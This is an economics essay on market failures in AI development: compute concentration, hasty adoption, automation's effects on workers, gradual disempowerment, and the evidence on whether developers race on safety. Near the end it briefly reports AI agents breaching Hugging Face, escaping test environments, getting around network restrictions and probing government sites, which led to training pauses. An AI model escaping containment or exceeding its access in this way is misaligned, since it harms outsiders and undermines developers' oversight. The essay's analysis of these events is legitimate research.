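Corrigan's stronger point is that large technology firms control much of the computing power and data that AI developers need, and many of the products through which AI reaches customers. These firms can use that control to favour their own models or their partners'. According to the OECD, three cloud providers had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for the processors used in AI. Corrigan wants more competition among suppliers of computing power, fairer conditions for smaller model developers and open distribution channels.

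Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave these other markets out, so they don't answer this part of his argument. A government could follow both pieces of advice by leaving model prices alone and stopping a cloud company from refusing to serve its rivals. Neither side gives much attention to whether faster innovation is always good. If new capabilities put outsiders at risk, the amount of market power that produces the most innovation may not be best for society.

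### What would make a lead last

Current data provide much better evidence of copying than of monopoly pricing. Open models follow the leading ones within months at a fraction of the price, and customers get most of the benefit. The evidence for market power is strongest in chips and cloud computing. Among model developers, a few firms hold most of the market, but their shares change and the price of any given capability keeps falling.

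Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines when such a pattern could break down. His model concerns two competing economies, but part of it also applies to firms. Suppose a leader is ahead both in technology and in how widely people use that technology. Both leads shrink over time, at rates a and b, as the follower copies and catches up. But wider use teaches the leader how to improve the technology, with strength β, and better technology brings wider use, with strength ρ. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

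β × ρ > a × b.

If both leads shrink by 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.15, the left-hand side is 0.0225 and the follower catches up. When both are 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.0625 and the leader pulls away. Distillation and open weights make a permanent lead less likely because they speed up copying, which raises a.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations. The leader and the follower converged in about a fifth of them, while in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these extreme cases, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing AI progress, and in nearly all the rest the leader used its extra income to buy hardware that the follower couldn't match. These shares are not forecasts. Nobody knows how likely self-reinforcing progress is, so Sytsma chose a range of assumptions, and more than 60 per cent of the simulations had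 it from the start.

A firm can usually catch up faster than a country, because it can hire its rival's staff and rent the same computers. But if the owners of the largest data centres reserved them for their own models, followers would find it much harder to use what they had copied.

Customers may also become harder to win over. A company can switch chatbot suppliers in an afternoon, but an agent with access to the company's files, passwords and accounts is harder to replace. The OECD expects security concerns to strengthen this effect and favour large firms that can sell AI and security together.

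The greatest change would come if a developer stopped selling its best model and used it only for its own research. Rivals couldn't distil a model they had no access to, and the developer could keep improving it without revealing how far ahead it was. It would give up revenue, so this makes sense only if the model speeds up research enough to be worth more inside the company than on the market.

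## Adopting AI faster than society would choose

Even if developers sold safe models at efficient prices, their customers could adopt them too quickly. For example, a company might give an AI agent access to its accounts, a school might let pupils write essays with a chatbot, and a ministry might stop hiring junior staff. None of these decisions alone is likely to cause a disaster, but together they can do lasting damage if each organisation ignores the harm its choice does to other people.

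### When it pays to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger simply by waiting, because each year without bad news makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. A sector should switch once

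G > μ × λ × η × K.

G is the gain from using the new technology for a year. μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if so. η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and K is society's total loss if it gets stuck.

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent a year and η is one half. A sector should therefore switch only if a year's gain exceeds 0.5 per cent of K. After 20 years without harm, μ falls to 8.4 per cent and the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent of K.

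The damage in a stuck sector ranges from one to five times its output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the formulas imply that no sector should switch for 18 years, half should have switched by year 35, and all should have switched by about year 43. If the new technology instead improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is because society in the model discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, so permanent damage growing at 2.6 per cent is worth 71 times its first-year amount, while damage growing at 3.8 per cent is worth 500 times. Faster growth also makes the benefits worth more, but a short delay loses only a little of them.

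These waits are long partly because the two technologies start out equally good. If the new technology were 30 per cent better from the beginning, a few sectors should switch immediately and the last after about 33 years. The exact dates deserve little weight because they depend on this starting assumption.

Firms switch too early because they count only part of the damage. In the illustration, a firm in the most harmful sector counts damage of 2.2 times its output instead of five times, and switches after about 31 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

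This failure disappears if firms have to pay for all the damage. It also disappears if every sector can switch back and firms bear enough of the damage to want to.

### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that society can discover the harm only if people use the technology. Society therefore learns nothing by waiting, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

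Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does harm of 30 in both. Its expected value is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 per period, so it isn't worth using if nobody will learn whether it is harmful. But suppose that using it everywhere for one period would show this for certain. Society would then keep it for the second period only if it was safe, which gives that period an expected value of 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. Adopting it everywhere in the first period therefore has a total expected value of −0.5 + 6.5 = 6.

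If society can't reverse adoption, it has to live with a harmful technology wherever it is in use. If the chance of discovering the harm also equals the share of places that use the technology, the best choice is to start in about 46 per cent of places. The table compares these results with those for a laboratory test that would reveal the harm after one period, without anyone using the technology.

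| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt everywhere now (worth 6) | Start in 46% of places (worth 1) |
| Through laboratory tests | Wait for the test (worth 6.5) | Wait for the test (worth 6.5) |

The disagreement is therefore about how people discover a technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman think society can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratory tests miss the ways people change their behaviour once a technology is widely used. For example, a test can't show what happens to pupils who never learn to draft an essay, even though it can show that a model will explain how to make a poison.

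Both papers use education as an example. Gans notes that AI could demotivate students at first but give them personal tuition later, while Acemoglu and Lensman warn that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning. If both are right, schools belong in the top right of the table, and some should start using AI while others wait. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) similarly calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

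Learning through use could make firms adopt too slowly, because each may wait to learn from another's mistakes, as developers sometimes do in Choi and colleagues' model. Gans's model has a single planner and no competing firms, so it doesn't show when waiting would slow adoption more than ignoring damage speeds it up.

### When a lost job is a market failure

Automation can do harm even when the technology works perfectly. Suppose a firm replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000, and the worker finds another job at $35,000. The worker loses $15,000 a year, while the firm and its customers gain $30,000. Blocking the change would cost the firm and its customers twice what it would save the worker. Compensating the worker may be fair, but the wage loss alone isn't a market failure.

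Suppose the worker finds no other job and has no other valuable use for the time. The worker loses $50,000 and everyone else gains $30,000, so the layoff destroys $20,000 of value. The worker and the employer would both do better if the worker kept the job at $19,000, which is less than the AI costs. If a minimum wage or a fixed pay scale prevents this, the layoff is inefficient.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) identify a different obstacle. Displaced workers take time to move into new work and can borrow little while they do. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms ignore how automation cuts these workers' incomes early in the transition, when they can borrow little to make up for the loss.

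Suppose automating quickly costs a worker $20,000 this year but makes the economy more productive, which raises the worker's income by $23,000 two years later. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the later gain is worth about $20,900 today, so a worker who could borrow would accept the exchange. A worker who can't borrow has to fall behind on the rent, and may value a dollar in two years at only 70 cents today. The later gain is then worth only $16,100, less than the loss. Firms still use the market interest rate to decide how fast to automate.

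Economists had already proposed taxing robots, but Beraja and Zorzi point out that the earlier models treated automation as efficient and used the tax to redistribute income. In their own model, a government with no interest in redistribution would still slow automation. They put the welfare gain at 4 per cent in the 2022 version of the paper, and found important gains even alongside generous social insurance. The result depends on the government being unable to get enough money to displaced workers by other means. If workers could borrow freely against their future wages, this reason for slowing automation would disappear.

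### The customers that layoffs take away

Displaced workers also buy less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that this leads firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits. A firm that automates a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then spends less on the industry's products, by an amount

ℓ = (share of income spent on the industry's products) × (share of lost income not replaced) × wage.

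With N equal firms, the one that made the layoff loses only ℓ/N of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that maximises their joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k.

In one of the paper's illustrations, there are seven firms and k is 1. AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of what they lose. Each firm then automates 65 per cent of its tasks instead of the jointly best 35 per cent. Profits are 4.5 per cent lower and workers' incomes 28 per cent lower than if every firm automated 35 per cent.

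The excess automation disappears if there is only one firm, or if displaced workers recover all their income. If those workers move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. More productive AI increases the excess, because each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all firms do it.

An agreement to hold back wouldn't last in this model, because each firm does best at 65 per cent whatever the others do. Firms also choose only once, so they can't respond if a rival breaks the agreement. Two developers can sustain pacing by watching each other and responding, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think firms couldn't observe or verify how much of a rival's work AI does.

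The algebra is correct, but the paper's claim of a loss to both workers and owners leaves out other customers. The industry produces the same quantity at either level of automation, so lower spending only reduces the price. In the illustration, the price is about 6 per cent lower at 65 per cent automation than at 35 per cent. Part of the revenue that firms lose is therefore a transfer to buyers who don't work in the industry, and the paper's totals of wages and profits don't count that gain.

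Whether the extra automation is wasteful depends on what the displaced workers do next. Raising automation from 35 to 65 per cent costs the firm 80 per cent of a wage, in AI and integration, for each worker it releases. That is worthwhile for society only if the workers produce more than 80 per cent of their old wage elsewhere. In the illustration they recover only 30 per cent, so the extra automation is wasteful because workers end up idle or in much less productive jobs, as in the example of the worker who finds no other job.

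The size of the effect also depends on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. If software workers spent only 1 per cent of their income on software, the excess automation in the same illustration would fall from 30 percentage points to 0.6. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, a single-industry model understates the problem, because layoffs reduce spending in every other industry too. But central banks and governments can usually offset a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates or taxes. The demand failure would be serious mainly if layoffs came faster than policymakers could respond.

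### What has happened to adoption and jobs

AI adoption is spreading, but in late 2025 only about 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey that they had used it in the previous two weeks. A few companies have gone much further. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat this as evidence of the race they describe, but executives may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring.

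Employment data show no general displacement of workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the 11 occupations studied, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone.

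Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment in this group 19 per cent below that of its peers.

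The cause is still disputed. *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, a critique of the first version, argues that economists are looking for young workers in the wrong places. If some have moved to work that payroll records don't cover, the records overstate the loss. Software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, though Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to remove the effects of shocks to particular firms.

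Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap alone wouldn't show a market failure. Young people who can't borrow while they look for other work would fit Beraja and Zorzi's model. The demand failure would need much wider job losses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect its distinctive sign to be falling profits during mass layoffs. They acknowledge that displacement hasn't reached that scale, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

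A more direct externality may affect young workers. Junior employees learn by doing simple tasks, and many later take their skills to another employer. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $20,000 more than AI would, and the training is worth $15,000 to that firm and $15,000 to later employers. The training is worth $30,000 in total, but the firm chooses the AI because it would get only half of that. Trainees could pay for the training by accepting lower wages, but only if they can afford to.

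### Gradual disempowerment as an economic argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger loss that could build up from decisions like these. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose income, bargaining power and the ability to steer the economy through what they buy.

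In the milder version, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In the more extreme version, they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous. Neither version requires a sudden jump in capabilities or AI systems that deliberately seek power.

The steps involve several kinds of problem:

| Step in the argument | Type of problem |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls | Distributional, unless a market failure slows workers' adjustment |
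| Firms drop human oversight to keep up with rivals | Externality, if outsiders bear some of the harm |
| People stop learning skills that AI may replace | Coordination problem, if the expectation fulfils itself |
| Labour bears taxes and rules that AI avoids | Distortion created by policy |
| AI outbids people for land and energy | Distributional |
| Governments no longer need citizens' work or taxes | Political |

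Competition to drop oversight is the clearest market failure. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can save $1 million a year by letting AI make decisions that managers used to check. Each firm that does so also makes the economy harder for people to understand and correct, which causes $3 million of harm spread across everyone. The firm bears almost none of that harm, so all 1,000 drop the checks, saving $1 billion and causing $3 billion of harm. If unchecked decisions harmed only the firm making them, it would keep the checks whenever they were worth their cost. Kulveit and colleagues show why firms would feel pressure to drop oversight, but they don't measure the harm to others, on which the market failure depends.

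Taxes can also make automation profitable when it wastes resources. If a worker costs a firm $60,000, of which $15,000 is tax, the firm will choose an AI that costs $50,000, even though the worker's time is worth at most $45,000. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. A government could remove this distortion without deciding how much automation there should be.

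By contrast, higher prices for land and energy aren't a market failure. They hurt people who rent and benefit people who own. Someone with no land, shares or job could become destitute even if every market worked efficiently. The economic definition of market failure therefore leaves out one of the worst outcomes in the paper.

The argument depends most on its political step. Redistribution could protect people who lost their wages, and the law could require human oversight. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments, and governments that rely on taxes from AI profits to have less reason to represent citizens. If that happens, governments stop trying to correct market failures.

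Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Feedback in the scenarios only makes things worse, whereas historically people have organised, resisted and changed direction. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause social conflict before the technology arrives, much as the expectation of a bank failure can cause one.

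Gradual progress strengthens this objection because people have time to notice what they are losing. But resistance has a free-rider problem too, since everyone benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they joined it. Strikes also work less well once AI can do the strikers' jobs. People would therefore have to act while employers and governments still need them, before most of the harm appears.

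### The case that slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have that time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products across the economy. New models can appear every few weeks while hospitals, banks and courts take decades to reorganise around them. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layouts and working practices to benefit from it.

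Headline adoption figures can also exaggerate how much people rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control as AI spreads, with more jobs consisting of directing and supervising it.

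If they are right, much of the harm from hasty automation shrinks. Displaced workers have longer to retrain, older workers can retire instead of losing their jobs, and central banks have time to support spending. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, excess automation falls by six sevenths if workers recover 90 per cent of their lost income instead of 30 per cent. Legislators can also respond to problems in one industry before those problems reach the next.

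However, firms may be slow to adopt AI for reasons that have nothing to do with harm to others. A bank that delays an AI system because its old software is hard to replace will still ignore any damage the system does to outsiders. Even slow adoption can get ahead of the evidence that a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company that made it knew how well it worked. When researchers tested it independently, it missed two thirds of cases.

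The pace of adoption also differs between industries. Forty years may be a reasonable estimate for hospitals, but software companies can change their tools without rebuilding a factory or waiting for a regulator. Their employees may therefore have far less time to adapt than nurses or judges.

The reorganisation that slows adoption also makes it harder to reverse. A factory that had rebuilt its floor around electric motors couldn't easily return to steam, and a bank that has dismissed its loan officers and redesigned its procedures around AI will struggle to return to its old methods. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this raises η, so society should wait longer before such organisations switch. Slow adoption gives institutions time to learn from the first adopters, but those adopters may already be unable to act on the lessons.

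## Finding market failures in the evidence

Most of the failures described so far are predicted by economic models, and ordinary competition can produce the same behavior. A developer that tests an AI model for two weeks instead of six may be testing less thoroughly, or it may have found a faster way to test. To establish a market failure, a researcher has to show that the choice harmed other people more than it benefited the firm and its customers, and that the firm's incentives led to it.

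### Comparing private and outside losses

The most direct test uses a developer's own records of faults. For each fault, the researcher needs the cost of fixing it and the losses it is expected to cause the developer, its customers and everyone else. Suppose a fix costs $2 million and would save the developer $500,000, its customers $1 million and everyone else $6 million. Even if customers paid the developer the full $1 million the fix would save them, the developer would gain only $1.5 million from spending $2 million. Leaving the fault in place would be a market failure, because the fix would save $7.5 million in total, more than it costs.

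Besides market failure, the main explanation for a missing precaution is that nobody had thought of it, even if it looks obvious and cheap after an accident. It is therefore fairer to look only at faults the developer had already recorded, and compare how quickly it repaired them. If it repairs faults that hurt customers in five days and equally serious faults that hurt strangers in 30, it probably gives strangers' losses less weight. Faults that hurt strangers could also be harder to repair, so it would help to know whether the gap narrows after a court makes developers liable.

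Outsiders bore much of the harm from the break-ins of 2026, but the test for a market failure also depends on what prevention would have cost. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI responded to its agents' breach of Hugging Face by cutting its frontier training environments off from the live internet and building a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI could probably have taken similar precautions earlier. But it hasn't published how much they slow its research, so outsiders can't compare that cost with the harm.

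### Safety effort around a rival's launch

If racing reduces care, we would expect a developer to test less when a rival has just launched a similar product. Researchers would measure testing by the days, staff and computing power devoted to it. They would have to account for changes in testing that would have happened without the rival's launch.

Suppose a company tests its coding models and its image models for 40 days each. After a rival launches a strong coding model, the company tests coding models for 25 days and image models for 34. Reasons that both products share, such as better software, account for six of the 15 days cut from coding tests. The launch may explain the other nine.

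Rivals often launch at similar times because they all gain access to the same new method or chip. That method may also make testing easier, in which case the nine days would have nothing to do with the rival. A company that hears rumours of a launch may rush beforehand, which would hide part of the effect. The researcher should therefore also check whether accidents became more common after release.

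There are also few frontier releases. Suppose testing times typically vary by 20 days from one release to the next. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-day effect of pressure from a rival, a researcher would need about 63 releases under that pressure and 63 without it. With the 17 models that led Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026, the effect would have to be about 27 days for the researcher to have the same chance of detecting it.

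Even when a rival's launch does cause a firm to release earlier, the result may be efficient. If releasing two weeks earlier brings customers $50 million of benefits and adds $10 million of expected harm, the rival's launch has produced a net benefit.

### Limits that bind one firm or all of them

If firms want to escape a race, each should accept a limit that applies to all of them but reject the same limit if it applies only to itself. Researchers can look for this pattern in company policies, lobbying and conditional promises. They can also survey managers, randomly varying how many rivals each manager is told would also slow down. Firms can take similar public positions for different reasons, so researchers need to examine the details of the proposed limit.

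| Why a firm supports a limit | Would it slow down alone? | Does it want close rivals to slow down? | Does it want the same costs on small firms that add little danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is stuck in a race | No | Yes | No |
| It wants protection from competitors | No | Yes, if they lose more than it does | Yes |
| Customers or courts reward its care | Yes | It doesn't need them to | No |
| It wants good publicity | Only if that is cheap or hard to check | Yes, while no law is likely | No |

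A price-fixing cartel would also pass this test, so the researcher still needs evidence about outsiders and customers to know whether society would gain from the limit.

### Changes in competition with unrelated causes

Competition and safety can influence each other. A dangerous product may drive rivals out of a market or attract new ones who promise to do better. The clearest evidence therefore comes from events that change competition for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a fire at a data centre or a copyright ruling might delay one developer by three months. If its closest competitors then test for longer than developers selling different products, competition was probably shortening their tests.

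The event must not affect safety in any other way. A worldwide chip shortage would fail this condition, because it would slow the rival but also leave the first developer with less computing power for its own tests. A change in export controls might alter both competition and government scrutiny.

### Rushed science

The best-measured example of a race lowering quality comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and those who publish first get most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this race using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates each structure and scores how well it fits the experimental data. The score doesn't depend on how important or popular the protein is.

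Their main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first found for its protein. They used facts that researchers knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers had already discussed it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. They call this prediction the project's potential. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already submitted the same structure when the winner's became public.

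Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were:

- 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be races;
- more than two months faster;
- about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

If quality scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations takes an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

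Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell as potential rose because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecules made little difference. They also compared other researchers with publicly funded groups whose task was to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other researchers, so they had less reason to fear that someone would publish first. If important proteins were just harder, quality should have fallen equally in both groups as potential rose, but it fell more among the researchers who were competing.

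In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists from several fields believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The answers were hypothetical, but random assignment rules out project difficulty as the explanation.

Later teams eventually restored most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Each repeat cost about $120,000, more than it would have cost the first team to take more care. From that figure, Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 repairing rushed work, enough to pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 new structures.

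The evidence has some weaknesses. The recorded dates leave out the time spent growing protein crystals, often the slowest step, so Hill and Stein are more cautious about the effect on speed than about the effect on quality. The publicly funded groups may also have had different equipment and habits. Still, a single flaw would not explain the results of both the archive comparison and the survey.

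A race can have this effect even without a huge prize. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, though they received less attention. AI developers also compete for temporary leads, so this finding supports the view that even a short lead can make them hurry.

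The biologists, however, worked in secret and could not respond to one another during a project, whereas AI developers can see one another's releases, which may help them hold back from rushing. A poor protein structure also costs little to replace compared with the damage from a serious AI accident, so the dollar figures don't measure how much AI developers lose or save by rushing.

### When competition improves safety

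In the 1990s, English hospitals negotiated prices with the bodies that paid for treatment. These buyers could see waiting times but not death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits by letting the quality of care, which buyers couldn't see, decline.

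A 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital, at prices fixed by the government. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals that had many neighbours with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where patients had a real choice, and spending didn't rise. The reform took effect in both kinds of area at the same time, but it could change competition greatly only where there were other hospitals nearby, so comparing the areas gave much of the evidence that a randomised experiment would give.

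AI developers set their own prices, and their customers can't observe rare failures, so their market looks more like the hospital market of the 1990s. But poor hospital care harms the patients themselves. Vehicle emissions tests are a closer match for harm to outsiders, because a driver wants the car to pass and other people breathe the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013), examined 28 million such tests in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Cleaner cars in areas with many garages might explain the higher pass rate, but wouldn't by themselves explain the greater loss of customers.

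All three results fit the earlier argument that competition improves whatever customers can see and want, which isn't always safety.

### Direct evidence on AI

The 2025 International AI Safety Report noted a lack of direct studies of how competition affects investment in AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies mainly on the logic of market failure, which is that a company can lose customers by doing extra testing and that many harms fall on third parties. It adds that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) similarly says that researchers still have to establish the predictions of race models in each setting.

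The closest thing to a direct test is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the risk of a setback if that participant won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

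The study's preregistered predictions failed. Participants took the unsafe option about as often at 60 per cent as at 90, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The results about competition came from later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. In one of the two most detailed regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one. The effect of being behind is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only one of them.

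Every participant had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. A version in which some participants developed alone would be more informative. But participants would still be playing for small sums, and their setbacks would hurt nobody else.

### What developers did under pressure

Some of the evidence from developers fits the race models closely. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Without a comparison group or accident rates, we can't tell from the report whether competition or greater efficiency explains the shorter testing time. OpenAI's safety policy from the same month is clearer evidence, because it allows the company to adjust its requirements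 if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's first model, in which only a firm with a lead may gain by slowing down alone.

Calls for joint restraint, made in the public letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are also consistent with a market failure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recalls that Anthropic let outside evaluators into the company unilaterally, but wanted governments and the industry to manage the pace of progress together. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, finds the same division between unilateral and joint action in the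 document that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public.

Other events contradict the simplest race model, in which a firm hurries regardless of what its rivals do. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, according to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after another model in training got around network restrictions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training and external tests in August.

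OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says the company wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new model than planned.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were moving. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect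 misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website.

### How much the pauses prove

Short pauses are compatible with more realistic race models. A firm that has already chosen its best speed loses very little by going slightly slower, because the gains nearly offset the losses. In Gan's baseline, a racing firm could arrive six weeks late with almost no net loss, while still moving far too fast for the industry as a whole.

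A six-week delay may matter more in the real market. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If that share also held for its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, losing a tenth of the revenue from these newer models for six weeks would cost Anthropic about $620 million.

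The most useful evidence from November is the difference between the rule Anthropic set for itself and the one it wants for everyone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, with safety work exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days. If both figures reflect Anthropic's real preferences, competition explains most of the 46- to 76-day gap. But the 14-day rule is an experiment, and the longer period is an opening position in a political negotiation. Amodei may also want a longer wait to protect the public from other developers, which would be a reason for the gap even if Anthropic faced no risk of losing customers.

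The pauses also don't show that developers were cooperating. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that their agents could break out of tests. If the danger is greater than everyone thought, each firm may slow down to protect itself, without expecting anything in return. A developer slowing down because its rival had would be evidence of cooperation.

Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training. The releases are weak evidence that Google refused to reciprocate, because it had probably planned them earlier and Anthropic had disclosed its delay only among the risks in its October filing. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people, but a firm gives up much less by making a proposal than by delaying its training.

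Outsiders can't fully verify Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

Public releases could become a misleading measure of restraint. According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some new models might never be released. If a developer withholds its best model from customers but uses it to build the next one, it may look cautious while speeding up. Researchers would need records of internal use to detect this.

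### Reputation, legal exposure and protection from rivals

Reputation can explain much of the restraint. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant says developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public and regulatory backlash. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage Anthropic's business, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

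A shared reputation gives developers some reason to be careful, but each considers only its own share of the industry's lost sales and would like the others to test more. Anthropic's warning to investors is therefore evidence of an externality between developers as well as a private incentive for care.

A delay may also be profitable if the good publicity raises the company's share price even slightly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. At the $1 trillion valuation Anthropic sought for its listing, a rise of 0.1 per cent is worth $1 billion to shareholders, more than the $620 million in the earlier example.

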